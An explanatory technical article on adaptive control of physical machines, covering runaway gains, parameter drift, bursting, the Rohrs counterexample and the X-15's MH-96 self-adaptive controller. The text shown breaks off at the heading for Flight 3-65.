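# Self-adjusting software in control of physical machines: why it is hard to predict and how it is kept within verified limits

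## Controllers that change their own parameters, and what happens when they drive machinery

Adaptive control is the branch of engineering concerned with controllers that change their own settings while they run a machine. It developed around the high-performance aircraft of the 1950s, which flew in such varied conditions that no single autopilot setting suited them all. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the engineering definition to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender described an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Neural networks that let a walking robot cope with a broken leg are also adaptive controllers. Adaptation is useful because machines wear and loads shift. The safety problem is that an hour into a run the settings may differ from the ones an engineer tested,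 and the controller's mistakes become physical movements of the machine.

### One car, one loop

A car's cruise control has nearly all the parts of these systems. Murray and Åström (2019), in *Cruise control*, model a 1,600 kg car that should hold 20 metres per second. The car is the *plant*, the physical thing under control. The throttle is the *actuator*, the part that turns a command into force or motion, and its command runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). A sensor measures the speed, and the controller subtracts it from the set speed to get an error, which it multiplies by the *gain*. Here the gain is 0.5, so a car running 1 m/s slow gets extra throttle equal to half the full range. The controller also adds up the error over time, multiplies the total by 0.1 and adds the result to the command, which removes small shortfalls that persist. The throttle changes the speed, which changes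 the next error and therefore the next throttle command. Engineers call this a *closed loop*.

On a flat road this car needs a throttle of about 0.17. When a 4° hill begins, the controller, which uses ordinary feedback with fixed gains, opens the throttle almost fully. The speed drops by less than 1 m/s, and the car is back at its set speed after 20 seconds.

Fixed gains have more trouble when the plant itself changes. In a simplified version of the same model, with a gain of 0.5, an error takes about 1.5 seconds to shrink by 63%. That time grows in proportion to mass, so it is about 1.1 seconds for a 1,200 kg car and 1.9 seconds for a 2,000 kg one, a difference no driver would mind. The plant changes much more when an aircraft triples its airspeed, because the force from its control surfaces grows roughly ninefold.

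So let the software change the gain. The gain is now an *adaptive parameter*, and the rule for changing it is the *adaptation law*. An early and famous one is the MIT rule, which Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958:

$$\dot{\theta} = -k\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}$$

Here θ is the parameter, k sets how fast θ changes, and e is the plant's output minus the output of a well-behaved reference plant. If the driver raises the set speed and the loaded car speeds up more slowly than the reference, e is negative. A higher gain would have made the car speed up faster, so ∂e/∂θ is positive. The negative e cancels the minus sign in the equation, and the gain goes up.

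Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, describe this as a second loop around the first. The inner loop controls the speed, and the outer loop controls the inner loop's performance. They also state the assumption that, for every condition the plant may get into, some setting of this same controller will work. Adaptation only searches for that setting, so it cannot succeed if none exists.

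### From fixed settings to self-changing software

Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes how engineers approve aircraft controllers whose parameters never change. They show that the control algorithm tolerates some error in the plant model, show that the code implements the specification exactly, and validate the whole system in flight. Adaptation complicates this process because two components then share the control task.

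A fixed controller can perform acceptably even when the plant it controls changes. Landau and colleagues simulated a lightly damped plant whose natural frequency falls from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. The plant also had fast behaviour that the design model left out, which engineers call *unmodelled dynamics*. An ordinary fixed controller did badly after the change. A fixed controller designed for robustness was a little slower at first but stayed acceptable throughout. Adding adaptation to the ordinary controller restored its original performance after a while, but left a small, fast oscillation from the unmodelled dynamics. Filtering the data removed the oscillation but slowed the adaptation. When they added the same adaptation to the robust controller, the oscillation never appeared. Their first conclusion, which these results support, was to do a robust design before adding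 adaptation.

The next method along the range is *gain scheduling*. Engineers work out good parameter values for many operating conditions beforehand and store them in a table, and the controller looks up the row that matches its current measurements. Airliner autopilots do this with speed and altitude. The software's behaviour changes a great deal in flight, but it uses only values that engineers have already examined. The method's weakness is that the measurements may not show how the plant will respond. If ice or damage changes the aircraft's response at a given speed and altitude, the controller still uses the same row and does not check whether those values worked.

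Software that adapts while it runs may compute values that are not in any table. How much this matters for safety depends on what someone checked in advance. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) illustrates this with a water heater that becomes hazardous if its outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds. In one version, the software chooses among ten controller settings that analysis and simulation have already shown to be safe. A continuous range would also work if the safety argument covered all of it. In another version, some settings are safe only under stated conditions, and the software must confirm that the conditions hold before using those settings. One aggressive setting, for example, is meant for fast inflow colder than 2 °C. In the least restricted version, the software changes the weights of a neural network while the heater runs.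 Nobody can check every possible network beforehand, so the software tests each candidate in simulation at run time, and some doubt about the result always remains.

The far end of the range is the *retained update*, a change that outlasts the run in which the software learned it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this persistence as a dividing line in *Who Improves the Robot?*, which grades robots by level of self-improvement. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a robot that, after deployment, updates its learned model of how its body responds, then retrains its control policy inside that model, with 2,048 policy updates for each step it takes in its environment. If the robot keeps the result, its next run starts from a policy that nobody examined before launch.

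### Frozen weights do not settle the question

Builders of robots that use neural networks often call a network frozen, meaning that its weights stopped changing when training ended. Some frozen networks are at the fixed end of the range. In a 2024 report on evidence for certifying machine-learnt aircraft components, NASA concentrated on feedforward networks trained offline. These keep no memory from one input to the next, so the weights and the current input determine the output.

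Many newer controllers have memory. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a single network on a vast number of randomly generated simulated robots, then ran it on real ones without changing its weights. Each command depends on earlier observations and commands. When they locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forward, then shifted its weight and was walking on three legs within two to three seconds, although no three-legged robot had appeared in training. When they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it found a gait that worked. They also ran the network on a two-legged machine with no ankle motor. It fell on the first trial, but they kept the record of the fall in the network's memory, and it walked stably on the third. The weights were the same in both trials, so the result of a test would have depended on which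 trial it covered.

*Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (2020) describes an established class of networks in which training encodes a learning algorithm in the weights. When those weights are frozen, the network can still learn, but the way it learns no longer changes.

The numbers that change can also be stored outside the network. In *SpikeWorld* (2026), the frozen model returns the same scores for the same sensory input before and after adaptation, which takes place in 28,848 bytes of separate, changeable state. *RoboAda* (2026) leaves the policy unchanged and rewrites its commands to suit the robot's current body. This improved five frozen policies under every change of body tried on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

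Memory counts as adaptation only if it changes how the controller reacts to new input. The cruise controller's running total of past error shifts the throttle up or down, but the controller still reacts to a fresh 1 m/s error exactly as before. The walking network's memory changes the reaction itself. It is useful for a reviewer to list every number that persists from one control step to the next and can alter how the controller responds, along with how long it persists. In the configuration Liu and colleagues describe, the memory reaches back at most about 18 seconds, whereas a gain adjusted by the MIT rule has no such limit.

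### What "predictable" means

A machine is *predictable*, in the sense used here, if one can calculate in advance a set of states that it will never leave under any disturbance up to an agreed size. Safety does not require forecasting the machine's exact path, which nobody can do for a car on a gusty day. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) sets up the general problem in these terms, with a state, a control input, disturbances that may have a known bound, and constraints that the state and input must satisfy.

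A toy loop shows the calculation. Let e be the error at each step, let the controller remove a fraction g of it, and let a disturbance w of size at most W add to it:

$$e_{k+1} = (1-g)\,e_k + w_k$$

As long as g lies between 0 and 2, the error obeys

$$|e_k| \le |1-g|^k\,|e_0| + \frac{W}{1-|1-g|}$$

The first term shrinks to zero, leaving the second as the permanent bound on the error. With W = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the error ends up within 0.2 of zero, whatever the disturbances are. The bound rises to 1.0 at g = 1.9, and there is no bound when g is 2 or more. An engineer who knows g can calculate this before the machine moves.

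Now let the software raise the gain whenever it finds an error, by a deliberately crude adaptation law:

$$g_{k+1} = g_k + 0.1\,e_k^2$$

The quantity to bound is now the pair (e, g), and e is multiplied by a factor that also changes. Landau and colleagues make the same point in continuous time. When the unknown parameter is treated as a state, the linear equation ẋ = ax becomes ẋ₁ = x₁x₂. Doubling the input to a linear loop doubles the response, so engineers can infer a lot about other tests from one, but they lose this shortcut when the equation contains a product of two states.

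The gain also depends on the machine's history. At step k it equals the starting gain plus a tenth of the sum of every squared error since the machine was switched on. Two machines of the same build, at the same speed on the same road, can respond differently to the same gust because one of them met rougher conditions earlier in its run. Testing at the starting gain covers only one of the gains the software can reach.

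If one can prove that g always stays between 0.2 and 1.8, the toy loop's guarantee holds again. For plants with several interacting states, the proof must also cover how the parameter changes, because switching between individually safe values can still destabilise them. A system's *verified limits* are the range of states, commands and parameter values for which proof, analysis or test has shown it to be safe. Schoellig and colleagues expect modern learning methods to be harder to verify than older adaptive ones because of their scale and opacity.

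### What actuators add

When software that only handles data fails, someone can often restore yesterday's backup and run the job again, although some failures are serious and permanent. Zhou and colleagues note that a robot's sensors give partial and noisy traces of what happened, that it must act in real time, that resets cost money, and that hardware breaks. A failed trial may also injure someone, which restoring the old parameters cannot undo.

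A human supervisor also has little time to intervene. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned of machine action "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is complete. He gave the example of a car that hits a wall before its driver can react to what the senses report. If a supervisor needs one second to notice trouble and press a button, the network of Liu and colleagues will have issued 50 commands by then, and the cruise-control car will have travelled 20 metres.

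Actuators can also reach the limits of their force or travel, a condition called *saturation*. On a 6° hill, the cruise controller commands more than full throttle. The running total of error keeps growing while the throttle is fully open, so the command stays too high even after the speed has recovered, unless the designer adds a correction for this. If the load is heavy enough, no gain can hold the speed. In Murray and Åström's model, full throttle in fourth gear yields about 2,110 newtons at 20 m/s, but a 2,000 kg car on that hill needs about 2,440. An adaptation law that does not account for the limit may still raise the gain.

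If a machine is unstable without control, like a rocket balancing on its thrust, actuator saturation limits how large a deviation it can recover from. Suppose a deviation x grows at a rate ax and the actuator can reduce it at a rate of at most b. Once x exceeds b/a, the deviation keeps growing even at full correction, whatever the software does. The control engineer Gunter Stein stressed this interaction between instability and saturation in his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, hosted by the Engineering and Technology History Wiki (ETHW).

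Another problem with trials is that a controller has to move a plant to learn about it. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that in 1960 the control theorist Feldbaum described a tension between probing, which improves knowledge of the plant, and caution, which keeps it stable. The ankleless robot needed its first fall to walk on the third trial. Such a fall is acceptable in a laboratory, but it would not be with a passenger on board.

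### Runaway

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Operability of Processes* (2006) notes that feedback can make a stable plant unstable. In the toy loop, a gain of 2.5 causes instability because each correction overshoots by one and a half times the error it was meant to remove. When the gain is fixed, though, this fault is present from the first test. A *runaway* is a loop in which larger errors in the machine's physical behaviour push the parameters further, and the new parameters produce still larger errors.

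The crude adaptation law above can do this. In one example, the gain starts at 0.5, there is no steady disturbance, and one sudden push creates an error of 3. After the loop settles, the same push occurs again.

| Step | Error, first push | Gain, first push | Error, second push | Gain, second push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.40 | −2.06 | 2.59 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 1.63 | 3.27 | 3.01 |
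| 3 | 0.38 | 1.66 | −6.57 | 4.08 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1.68 | 20.2 | 8.39 |

The response to the first push dies away and would pass any reasonable test. That push leaves the gain at 1.69, which is still stable, but the second push raises it past 2. With the gain fixed at 0.5, the loop would have recovered from both pushes and from any number after them.

No competent designer would use a law that can only raise the gain, but better laws have failed too. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that engineers soon found the MIT rule could cause instability, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter was long enough.

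A real machine would not reach an error of 20, because its actuator would saturate first. If the actuator can remove at most 4 units of error per step, then after the second push the error settles into a self-sustaining oscillation between about +1.6 and −2.4, called a *limit cycle*. From outside, the machine would appear to shake steadily, even though the gain in its software rises by about 0.8 every two steps.

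## How self-adjustment can make a controller run away

The crude law in the last example failed because two hard pushes drove up its gain. A less crude law can fail without any pushes, after the machine's error has kept shrinking for twenty minutes.

### A carriage on a moving belt

Picture a carriage on a belt that carries it away from its target at a steady speed d, while a motor drives it back at speed u. If x is the distance from the target in metres, the whole system is

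$$\dot{x}(t) = u(t) + d, \qquad u(t) = -k\,x(t-T), \qquad \dot{k} = \gamma x^2$$

The correction, with gain k, takes effect after a delay T that represents sensor processing, communication and motor lag. The adaptation law raises the gain at a rate set by γ as long as any distance remains. Let d = 1 m/s, γ = 1 and T = 0.1 s, with the gain starting at 1.

The gain changes slowly compared with the carriage, so at any moment the carriage sits roughly where the correction cancels the belt. That means kx = d, or x = d/k. Putting this into the adaptation law gives

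$$\dot{k} = \frac{\gamma d^2}{k^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad k^3 \approx 3\gamma d^2 t$$

With these numbers, the gain grows roughly as the cube root of 3t. It slows down all the time but never stops.

The delay limits how much gain the loop can take. At the limit, an oscillation x = sin ωt neither grows nor dies away. Its rate of change is ω cos ωt, and the delayed correction supplies −k sin(ωt − ωT). The two match only if ωT = π/2 and k = ω, so the loop is stable only while

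$$kT < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

For a delay of 0.1 s, the largest stable gain is about 15.7, and the gain reaches that value after about 1,290 seconds (21.5 minutes).

| Time | Gain k | Steady error | kT (limit 1.57) | Time for ringing after a bump to shrink by 63% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 5.7 | 18 cm | 0.57 | 0.14 s |
| 10 min | 12.2 | 8.2 cm | 1.22 | 0.55 s |
| 20 min | 15.3 | 6.5 cm | 1.53 | 5.9 s |
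| 21.5 min | 15.7 | 6.4 cm | 1.57 | never |

An engineer who ran a ten-minute test and watched the error would pass this controller. But the last column shows that the ringing after a bump to the carriage at minute 20 would last about ten times longer than after a bump at minute 10.

At 21.5 minutes the gain is barely past its limit, so if sensor noise has left a ripple of 1 mm, the ripple takes a little over a minute to grow to the size of the steady error. From then on, the square of the ripple adds noticeably to the adaptation law and the gain climbs faster. Less than 20 seconds later, the carriage is swinging by more than a metre. This is the same runaway as in the earlier example, but it takes much longer to start.

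The time to failure has a simple formula:

$$t_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{3\gamma d^2}\left(\frac{\pi}{2T}\right)^3$$

If the belt runs at one tenth of the speed, the failure takes a hundred times as long to appear, about a day and a half. At the original speed, setting γ to 10 makes the failure appear after about two minutes, so the ten-minute test would have caught it. Slow adaptation, though often the cautious choice, here delays the failure until after the test has ended.

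### Why the proof did not help

This adaptation law comes with a proof. Take away the belt and the delay, and the quantity

$$x^2 + \frac{k^2}{\gamma}$$

stays constant, because the fall in x² exactly pays for the rise in k². A carriage that starts 3 m from its target with a gain of 1 can therefore never reach a gain above √10, about 3.2. The proof is correct. It describes a machine with no steady disturbance and no delay, and no such machine exists.

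Restoring only the delay or only the belt does no great harm. If only the delay is restored, the gain from that start still settles at a safe value. With just the belt, the gain grows forever, but the loop is stable at every gain it reaches. The loop becomes unstable only when both are present, because the belt's disturbance raises the gain and the delay makes the loop unstable at the higher gain, so an engineer who tests for each separately will miss the problem.

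### Parameter drift

The gain's steady climb is an example of *parameter drift*, the slow, unbounded movement of an adaptive parameter driven by noise or disturbance rather than useful information. *Asymptotic Dynamics in Adaptive Gain Control* states that, for laws of the carriage's type, any nonzero measurement error or disturbance makes the gain grow indefinitely.

The x² law can only raise its parameter, because x² is never negative, but laws that can also lower a parameter drift too. Most of them multiply an error by a measured signal and add up the product over time. If the sensor picks up electrical hum, n, the hum appears in both the measured signal and the error, so their product contains n². This term is positive whether the hum is positive or negative, so averaging over a longer time does not remove it.

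Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the effect as a form of windup, like the growth of the cruise controller's running total while its throttle was fully open. An adaptation law also keeps a running total, and a disturbance that no parameter value can cancel keeps adding to it. Unlike the cruise controller's total, this one sets the gain of the loop, so its growth affects whether the loop is stable.

### Persistent excitation, and what a quiet machine cannot teach

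Drift would matter less if good data kept pulling the parameters back to their proper values. Whether it does depends on how much the machine's signals vary. Control theorists call a signal *persistently exciting* if, in every time window of some fixed length, it varies in enough independent ways to pin down all the parameters. For a vector φ of the signals that the adaptation law uses, the formal condition is that some window length T₀ and some α > 0 satisfy

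$$\int_t^{t+T_0} \varphi(\tau)\,\varphi(\tau)^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \;\ge\; \alpha I \qquad \text{for all } t$$

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose there are two parameters and both signals sit at 1. The controller then uses only the sum of the two parameters. Raise one by 5, lower the other by 5, and nothing observable changes, so no amount of such data can tell the two settings apart. A steady sine wave of one frequency is enough to separate two parameters, and more parameters need more frequencies.

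This puts good control at odds with learning. When a controller holds its machine perfectly still, the signals are constant and carry almost no information about how the machine would respond to other inputs. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that the output can follow its target well without persistent excitation. That is convenient, since most machines do monotonous work, but it also means that good tracking doesn't show that the parameters are right.

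For one standard class of adaptive systems, Narendra and Annaswamy showed in 1986 that everything in the system stays bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a constant times the largest disturbance. They also found a converse, that for some of these systems and some disturbances, certain reference signals send the parameter to minus infinity.

### Bursting

Long quiet periods can end in short, violent ones. Engineers call this *bursting*, and an example that Annaswamy and Fradkov take from Anderson (1985) shows how it comes about. The controller has two adaptive parameters and must hold an output y at 1. With the loop closed, each output follows from the one before:

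$$y_{n+1} = g\,y_n + h$$

One parameter determines g and the other determines h. The output can rest at exactly 1 whenever g + h = 1, so g = 0.2 with h = 0.8 looks the same at rest as g = −1.05 with h = 2.05. With the first pair, a disturbance of 0.01 dies out in a few steps. With the second, it changes sign and grows by 5% at every step, reaching about 1.3 after 100 steps.

While the output stays at 1, noise can move the parameters from one such pair towards the other with no visible effect. Once g gets close to −1, a small pulse sets off an oscillation. The oscillation gives the adaptation law enough information to find better parameters quickly, and the output settles. Then the drift begins again. A log of such a machine would show hours of excellent behaviour and a few seconds of oscillation, which an investigator could easily blame on a hardware fault such as a loose connector. Annaswamy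 and Fradkov hold that this can happen in any dynamic system that tries to identify and control a plant at the same time.

### Corrections that arrive late

Unmodelled dynamics can also push a parameter in the wrong direction. The simplest example is the MIT rule, which adjusts a parameter using the product of the error and the error's sensitivity to that parameter. If the two oscillate at the same frequency and one lags the other by an angle φ, their average product is proportional to cos φ. With a small lag, the rule moves the parameter toward its proper value. Past 90°, the cosine is negative and the rule moves the parameter away from that value. This increases the error, which makes the parameter move away faster.

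In the 1960s researchers replaced the reasoning behind the MIT rule with Lyapunov's, which holds that a system is stable if some energy-like quantity never increases as the system moves. The carriage's x² + k²/γ is such a quantity. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that the MIT rule had in effect used only part of such a quantity, because it included the output error but not the error in the parameters. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved a family of adaptive controllers stable.

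The proofs relied on assumptions about the plant. Landau and colleagues list those for a common sampled-time design: the designer knows the plant's exact delay, an upper limit on the complexity of its equations, and whether a positive command moves the output up or down. In continuous time, the corresponding assumptions meant that the relevant lag could not exceed 90° at any frequency. Bending structures, motors and filters all add lag, and at a high enough frequency they push it past 90°.

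High gain makes this worse because the loop responds to faster signals as the gain rises. At a gain of 1, the carriage barely reacts to a disturbance that repeats every 0.4 seconds, but at a gain of 15.7 it oscillates with exactly that period. *Instability analysis and improvement of robustness of adaptive control* uses simple examples to distinguish five kinds of instability, including parameter drift, overly fast adaptation, and instability at high frequency.

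### When the actuator has nothing left to give

Saturation corrupts the data from which the software adapts. If the controller commands 3 units of force and the motor delivers only 1.5, the machine responds to 1.5, but the software adjusts the gain as if the machine had received all 3.

After one minute, the carriage's gain is a safe 5.7. If the motor has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and the belt then speeds up to 1.7 m/s for ten seconds, the motor runs at full speed but the carriage still falls behind by 0.2 m every second. After ten seconds the carriage is about 2.2 m from its target, and the adaptation law has raised the gain to about 23, a larger rise than twenty minutes of drift caused. When the belt slows down again, the gain is already well past the stable limit of 15.7, and it keeps rising while the carriage returns.

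Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a way to avoid this problem. The software can calculate the gap between the command and what the actuator delivered, so a designer can treat the gap as a known disturbance and remove its estimated effect from the error before the software adapts. This keeps the gap from wrongly changing the parameters, but it doesn't give the motor any more power.

### The Rohrs counterexample

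In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) at MIT examined the main families of adaptive controllers then in the literature, all of which came with stability proofs. They concluded that engineers could not rely on any of them in a practical design, because the controllers were very likely to become unstable.

Their plant was deliberately ordinary:

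$$y = \frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}\;u$$

Each fraction describes how one part of the plant responds to inputs of different frequencies. The first is a simple lag with a time constant of one second, and it is the only part in the designer's model. The second, the neglected dynamics, is a heavily damped response that settles in a fraction of a second and leaves slow signals unchanged. The controller should make the plant respond like a lag with a time constant of one third of a second. It sets u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the reference command, and adapts both k_r and k_y.

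In the designer's model, the ideal values are k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. A standard stability calculation on the full plant shows that, with both parameters fixed, the loop is stable for any k_y between about −17 and just under 0.5. So a controller fixed at the ideal values has a very large stability margin, and the neglected dynamics would hardly affect it.

The runs below come from the journal version, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985). All started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, which give a stable loop.

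| Reference command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | Output and both parameters grow, then the loop goes unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Output appears to settle; k_y drifts until the loop goes unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 (constant) | Output settles for a long time; k_y drifts until the loop goes unstable |

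At 16.1 radians per second, the loop's lag reaches 180°, so a correction meant to oppose the error reinforces it. The adaptation mechanism creates a second problem. It multiplies the error by a signal, adds up the result, and multiplies by the signal again. Given a sine wave, it returns a sine wave of the same frequency whose size grows in proportion to time. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite-gain operator, because the ratio of its output to its input has no upper limit. This growth eventually makes the loop unstable. They note that when this happened in the first run, the parameter values were still well inside the range that is stable for a fixed controller. A monitor that only checked whether k_y was in that range would have missed the instability.

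The runs with a constant disturbance, or one at 8 radians per second, fail by drift. The 8-radian-per-second run is plotted over 560 seconds, until the instability begins, and for most of that time the output shows no sign of trouble. The drift occurred at every disturbance frequency tested. The time to failure varied inversely with the square of the part of the disturbance that remained at the output, as it does for the carriage.

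These disturbances are large. An error of 0.5 on a command of 2.0 is a quarter of the signal, and the constant disturbance of 3.0 is even larger. Rohrs and colleagues respond that a smaller disturbance has the same effect but takes longer. By the inverse-square rule, a tenth of the disturbance would stretch 560 seconds to about 15 hours. A missile's flight ends well before then, but a chemical plant runs for much longer. Rohrs and colleagues also acknowledge that their arguments about the mechanisms are partly heuristic and that they rely on simulations to check them.

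The conclusion softened between versions. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) corrected errors that Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic had found in the first simulations. They still concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed their reaction to disturbances. By 1985 the wording had changed from "will cause" instability to "can cause", and they considered the algorithms acceptable where a known stable backup controller, or some other "safety net", could guarantee control.

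### The replies

In a commentary printed directly after the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but disputed the explanation. He thought the infinite-gain argument overlooked that a constant command can determine only one parameter, while the controller was adjusting two. The parameters could therefore end up anywhere along a curve, and disturbances would move them along it until the unmodelled dynamics made the loop unstable.

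The numbers support his explanation of the drift cases. With a constant command, the Rohrs plant settles on its target whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y. Both the ideal pair (k_y, k_r) = (−1, 1.5) and the pair (−17, 17.5), at the edge of instability, satisfy this equation. The starting values in the simulations lie almost exactly on the same line. A constant command does not make the adaptation law move the gains toward one end of the line rather than the other.

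Åström's remedy was to vary the command, with enough low-frequency energy to outweigh noise and high-frequency signals. Where the designer cannot choose the command, the software can measure the excitation and, when the data are poor, either add small probing movements or switch adaptation off. He called this an application of the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated the argument that excitation would solve the problem. The command that ruined their first run, a constant plus a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, counts as sufficiently exciting by the usual definition, but excitation at the wrong frequency is worse than none. Even the right kind might give only a tiny tolerance for modelling error, so they called excitation one side of "a delicate engineering tradeoff".

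Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, made this precise. Their criterion weights the signal's energy at each frequency by the cosine of the lag there, as in the MIT rule, and sums over all the frequencies present. The cosine is positive when the lag is below 90° and negative when it is above. If the sum is positive, sufficiently slow adaptation is stable. If it is negative, the parameters drift however slowly the software adapts, even when the signals are persistently exciting.

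The two groups differ on filters. Kokotovic and colleagues show that a filter can improve stability by suppressing the harmful frequencies, if the designer knows which they are. Rohrs and colleagues had found that filtering the output error only moved the destabilising input to a lower frequency. Both can be right, because the benefit depends on knowing the plant, and the original complaint was that designers lack that knowledge. The criterion also applies only near normal operation, because it assumes that the signals do not depend on the parameters, which is true only there.

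According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, Anderson explained why the failures happened and when they would not. His 1985 example traced bursting to imperfect learning. In 1986 he and his colleagues studied the harder case, where the disturbance comes from the plant's own unmodelled dynamics and so grows with its motion. They showed that, with persistently exciting signals, the adaptive loop behaves locally like an averaged one whose errors decay exponentially, so it can tolerate some disturbance. Instead of changing the signals, other researchers changed the adaptation law to keep its parameters from drifting away.

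Following that second line, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that confining the parameter to a suitable range keeps a class of simple adaptive loops bounded for any bounded reference command, without requiring excitation. The class includes the plant and neglected dynamics of the Rohrs counterexample. Their equations leave out the output disturbances that caused the drift, and a bounded loop may still have a large error. Even so, the 1982 verdict no longer holds for adaptive control in general, though it still holds for laws used as published before then on plants with dynamics their designers left out.

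### Programs can be restricted, plants cannot

Engineers can verify self-changing software if they restrict it enough. Rice's theorem says that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given non-trivial property, but engineers only need to verify the program they use. They can write a controller with two parameters, a fixed update rule and hard limits, and prove what it does. They cannot restrict the plant in the same way. The carriage's software is a single multiplication and a single sum, so its behaviour is decidable, yet it fails because the proof left out a tenth of a second of delay. Rohrs and colleagues called it "futile" to try to model the unmodelled dynamics, since at high enough frequencies there are always more. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive loop stays stable if the unmodelled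 part of the plant, which can include the error of a neural-network model, is smaller than a fixed fraction of the signals' size. Engineers still have to show that the real machine meets this bound, which they cannot do by analysing the software.

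## The 1967 X-15 crash and whether adaptation caused it

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 research aircraft with an adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael J. Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Engineers still disagree about how much the adaptation contributed to the crash.

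The X-15 was a rocket plane that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and dropped. Three X-15s made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. Two had controllers whose gains stayed fixed unless the pilot selected others. The third, the X-15-3, flew 65 times with the MH-96, a "self-adaptive" controller from Minneapolis-Honeywell.

### How the MH-96 set its gains

An aircraft's control surfaces work by pushing against air, so they have almost no effect at the top of an X-15 flight and a large effect on the way down. The gain therefore has to rise as the air thins and fall as it thickens. The MH-96 adjusted the gain by testing how high it could go while the control loop remained stable, rather than by following a gain schedule.

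NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the controller worked. The pilot's stick set a desired rate of rotation, which a simple electronic model smoothed with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller compared the model's rate with the measured rate, multiplied the difference by the gain, and used the result to move the control surfaces.

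As the gain of such a loop nears its stable limit, the loop starts to oscillate at a characteristic frequency. A filter in the MH-96 passed only signals near that frequency, and a circuit compared their size with a fixed reference. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the comparison as

$$y = |G_f\,\delta| - k_{\text{set}}$$

where δ is the controller's output, G_f is the filter and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. A positive y lowered the gain and a negative y raised it.

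This law is much better than the carriage's because it can lower the gain, and does so when there is direct evidence of approaching instability. But it also deliberately kept the aircraft close to instability. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi (2025) note in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* that the design had almost no gain margin, so the gain had almost no room to rise before the loop went unstable, and that its designers did not explicitly consider how much extra lag the loop could tolerate.

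The gain changer also depended on one filtered signal, which could cause it to set the gain too low or too high. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, explain that turbulence, electrical noise and brisk stick movements all contain some energy at the filter's frequency. The circuit could not distinguish this energy from real oscillation, so it lowered the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain climbed past its stable limit.

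Slack in the control linkage could also leave the gain too high. At high altitude the gain rose to its maximum. During re-entry the control surfaces became effective again, but the slack absorbed small movements, so the loop did not oscillate and the gain stayed high. A disturbance large enough to take up the slack would then make the system oscillate.

### What adaptation bought

NASA's pilots rated the X-15-3 about the same as the fixed-gain aircraft in most phases of flight. It did better in thin air, particularly early in re-entry, when its high gain damped swings before the aerodynamic forces built up. On the simulator, engineers changed the aircraft's aerodynamics until nobody could fly it unaided, but it still handled acceptably with the MH-96. The designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data or a gain table.

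The system was also reliable. In 65 flights, it had only two persistent failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Eight other electronic components failed, but no one noticed until technicians found the failures on the ground. Duplicate channels and automatic gain changes had made up for these faults. This helps a pilot finish a flight, but the pilot may not know how little reserve is left.

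NASA also recorded drawbacks. Pilot commands and stray signals lowered the gain at bad moments. Gains above the stable limit, combined with mechanical nonlinearities and electrical saturation, caused growing motions in flight. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch commands had used all of the surfaces' available movement.

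The high gains also required filters to stop the controller from exciting vibrations in the tail. Late in development, engineers added a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies, but its extra lag caused limit cycles. The engineers reached an acceptable compromise only by lowering the whole permitted range of gains.

Thompson and Welsh were not convinced that the benefits justified all this. The fixed-gain X-15s had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6, and the pair advised designers to show that an adaptive system had a distinct advantage over a simpler one before choosing it.

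### Flight 3-65

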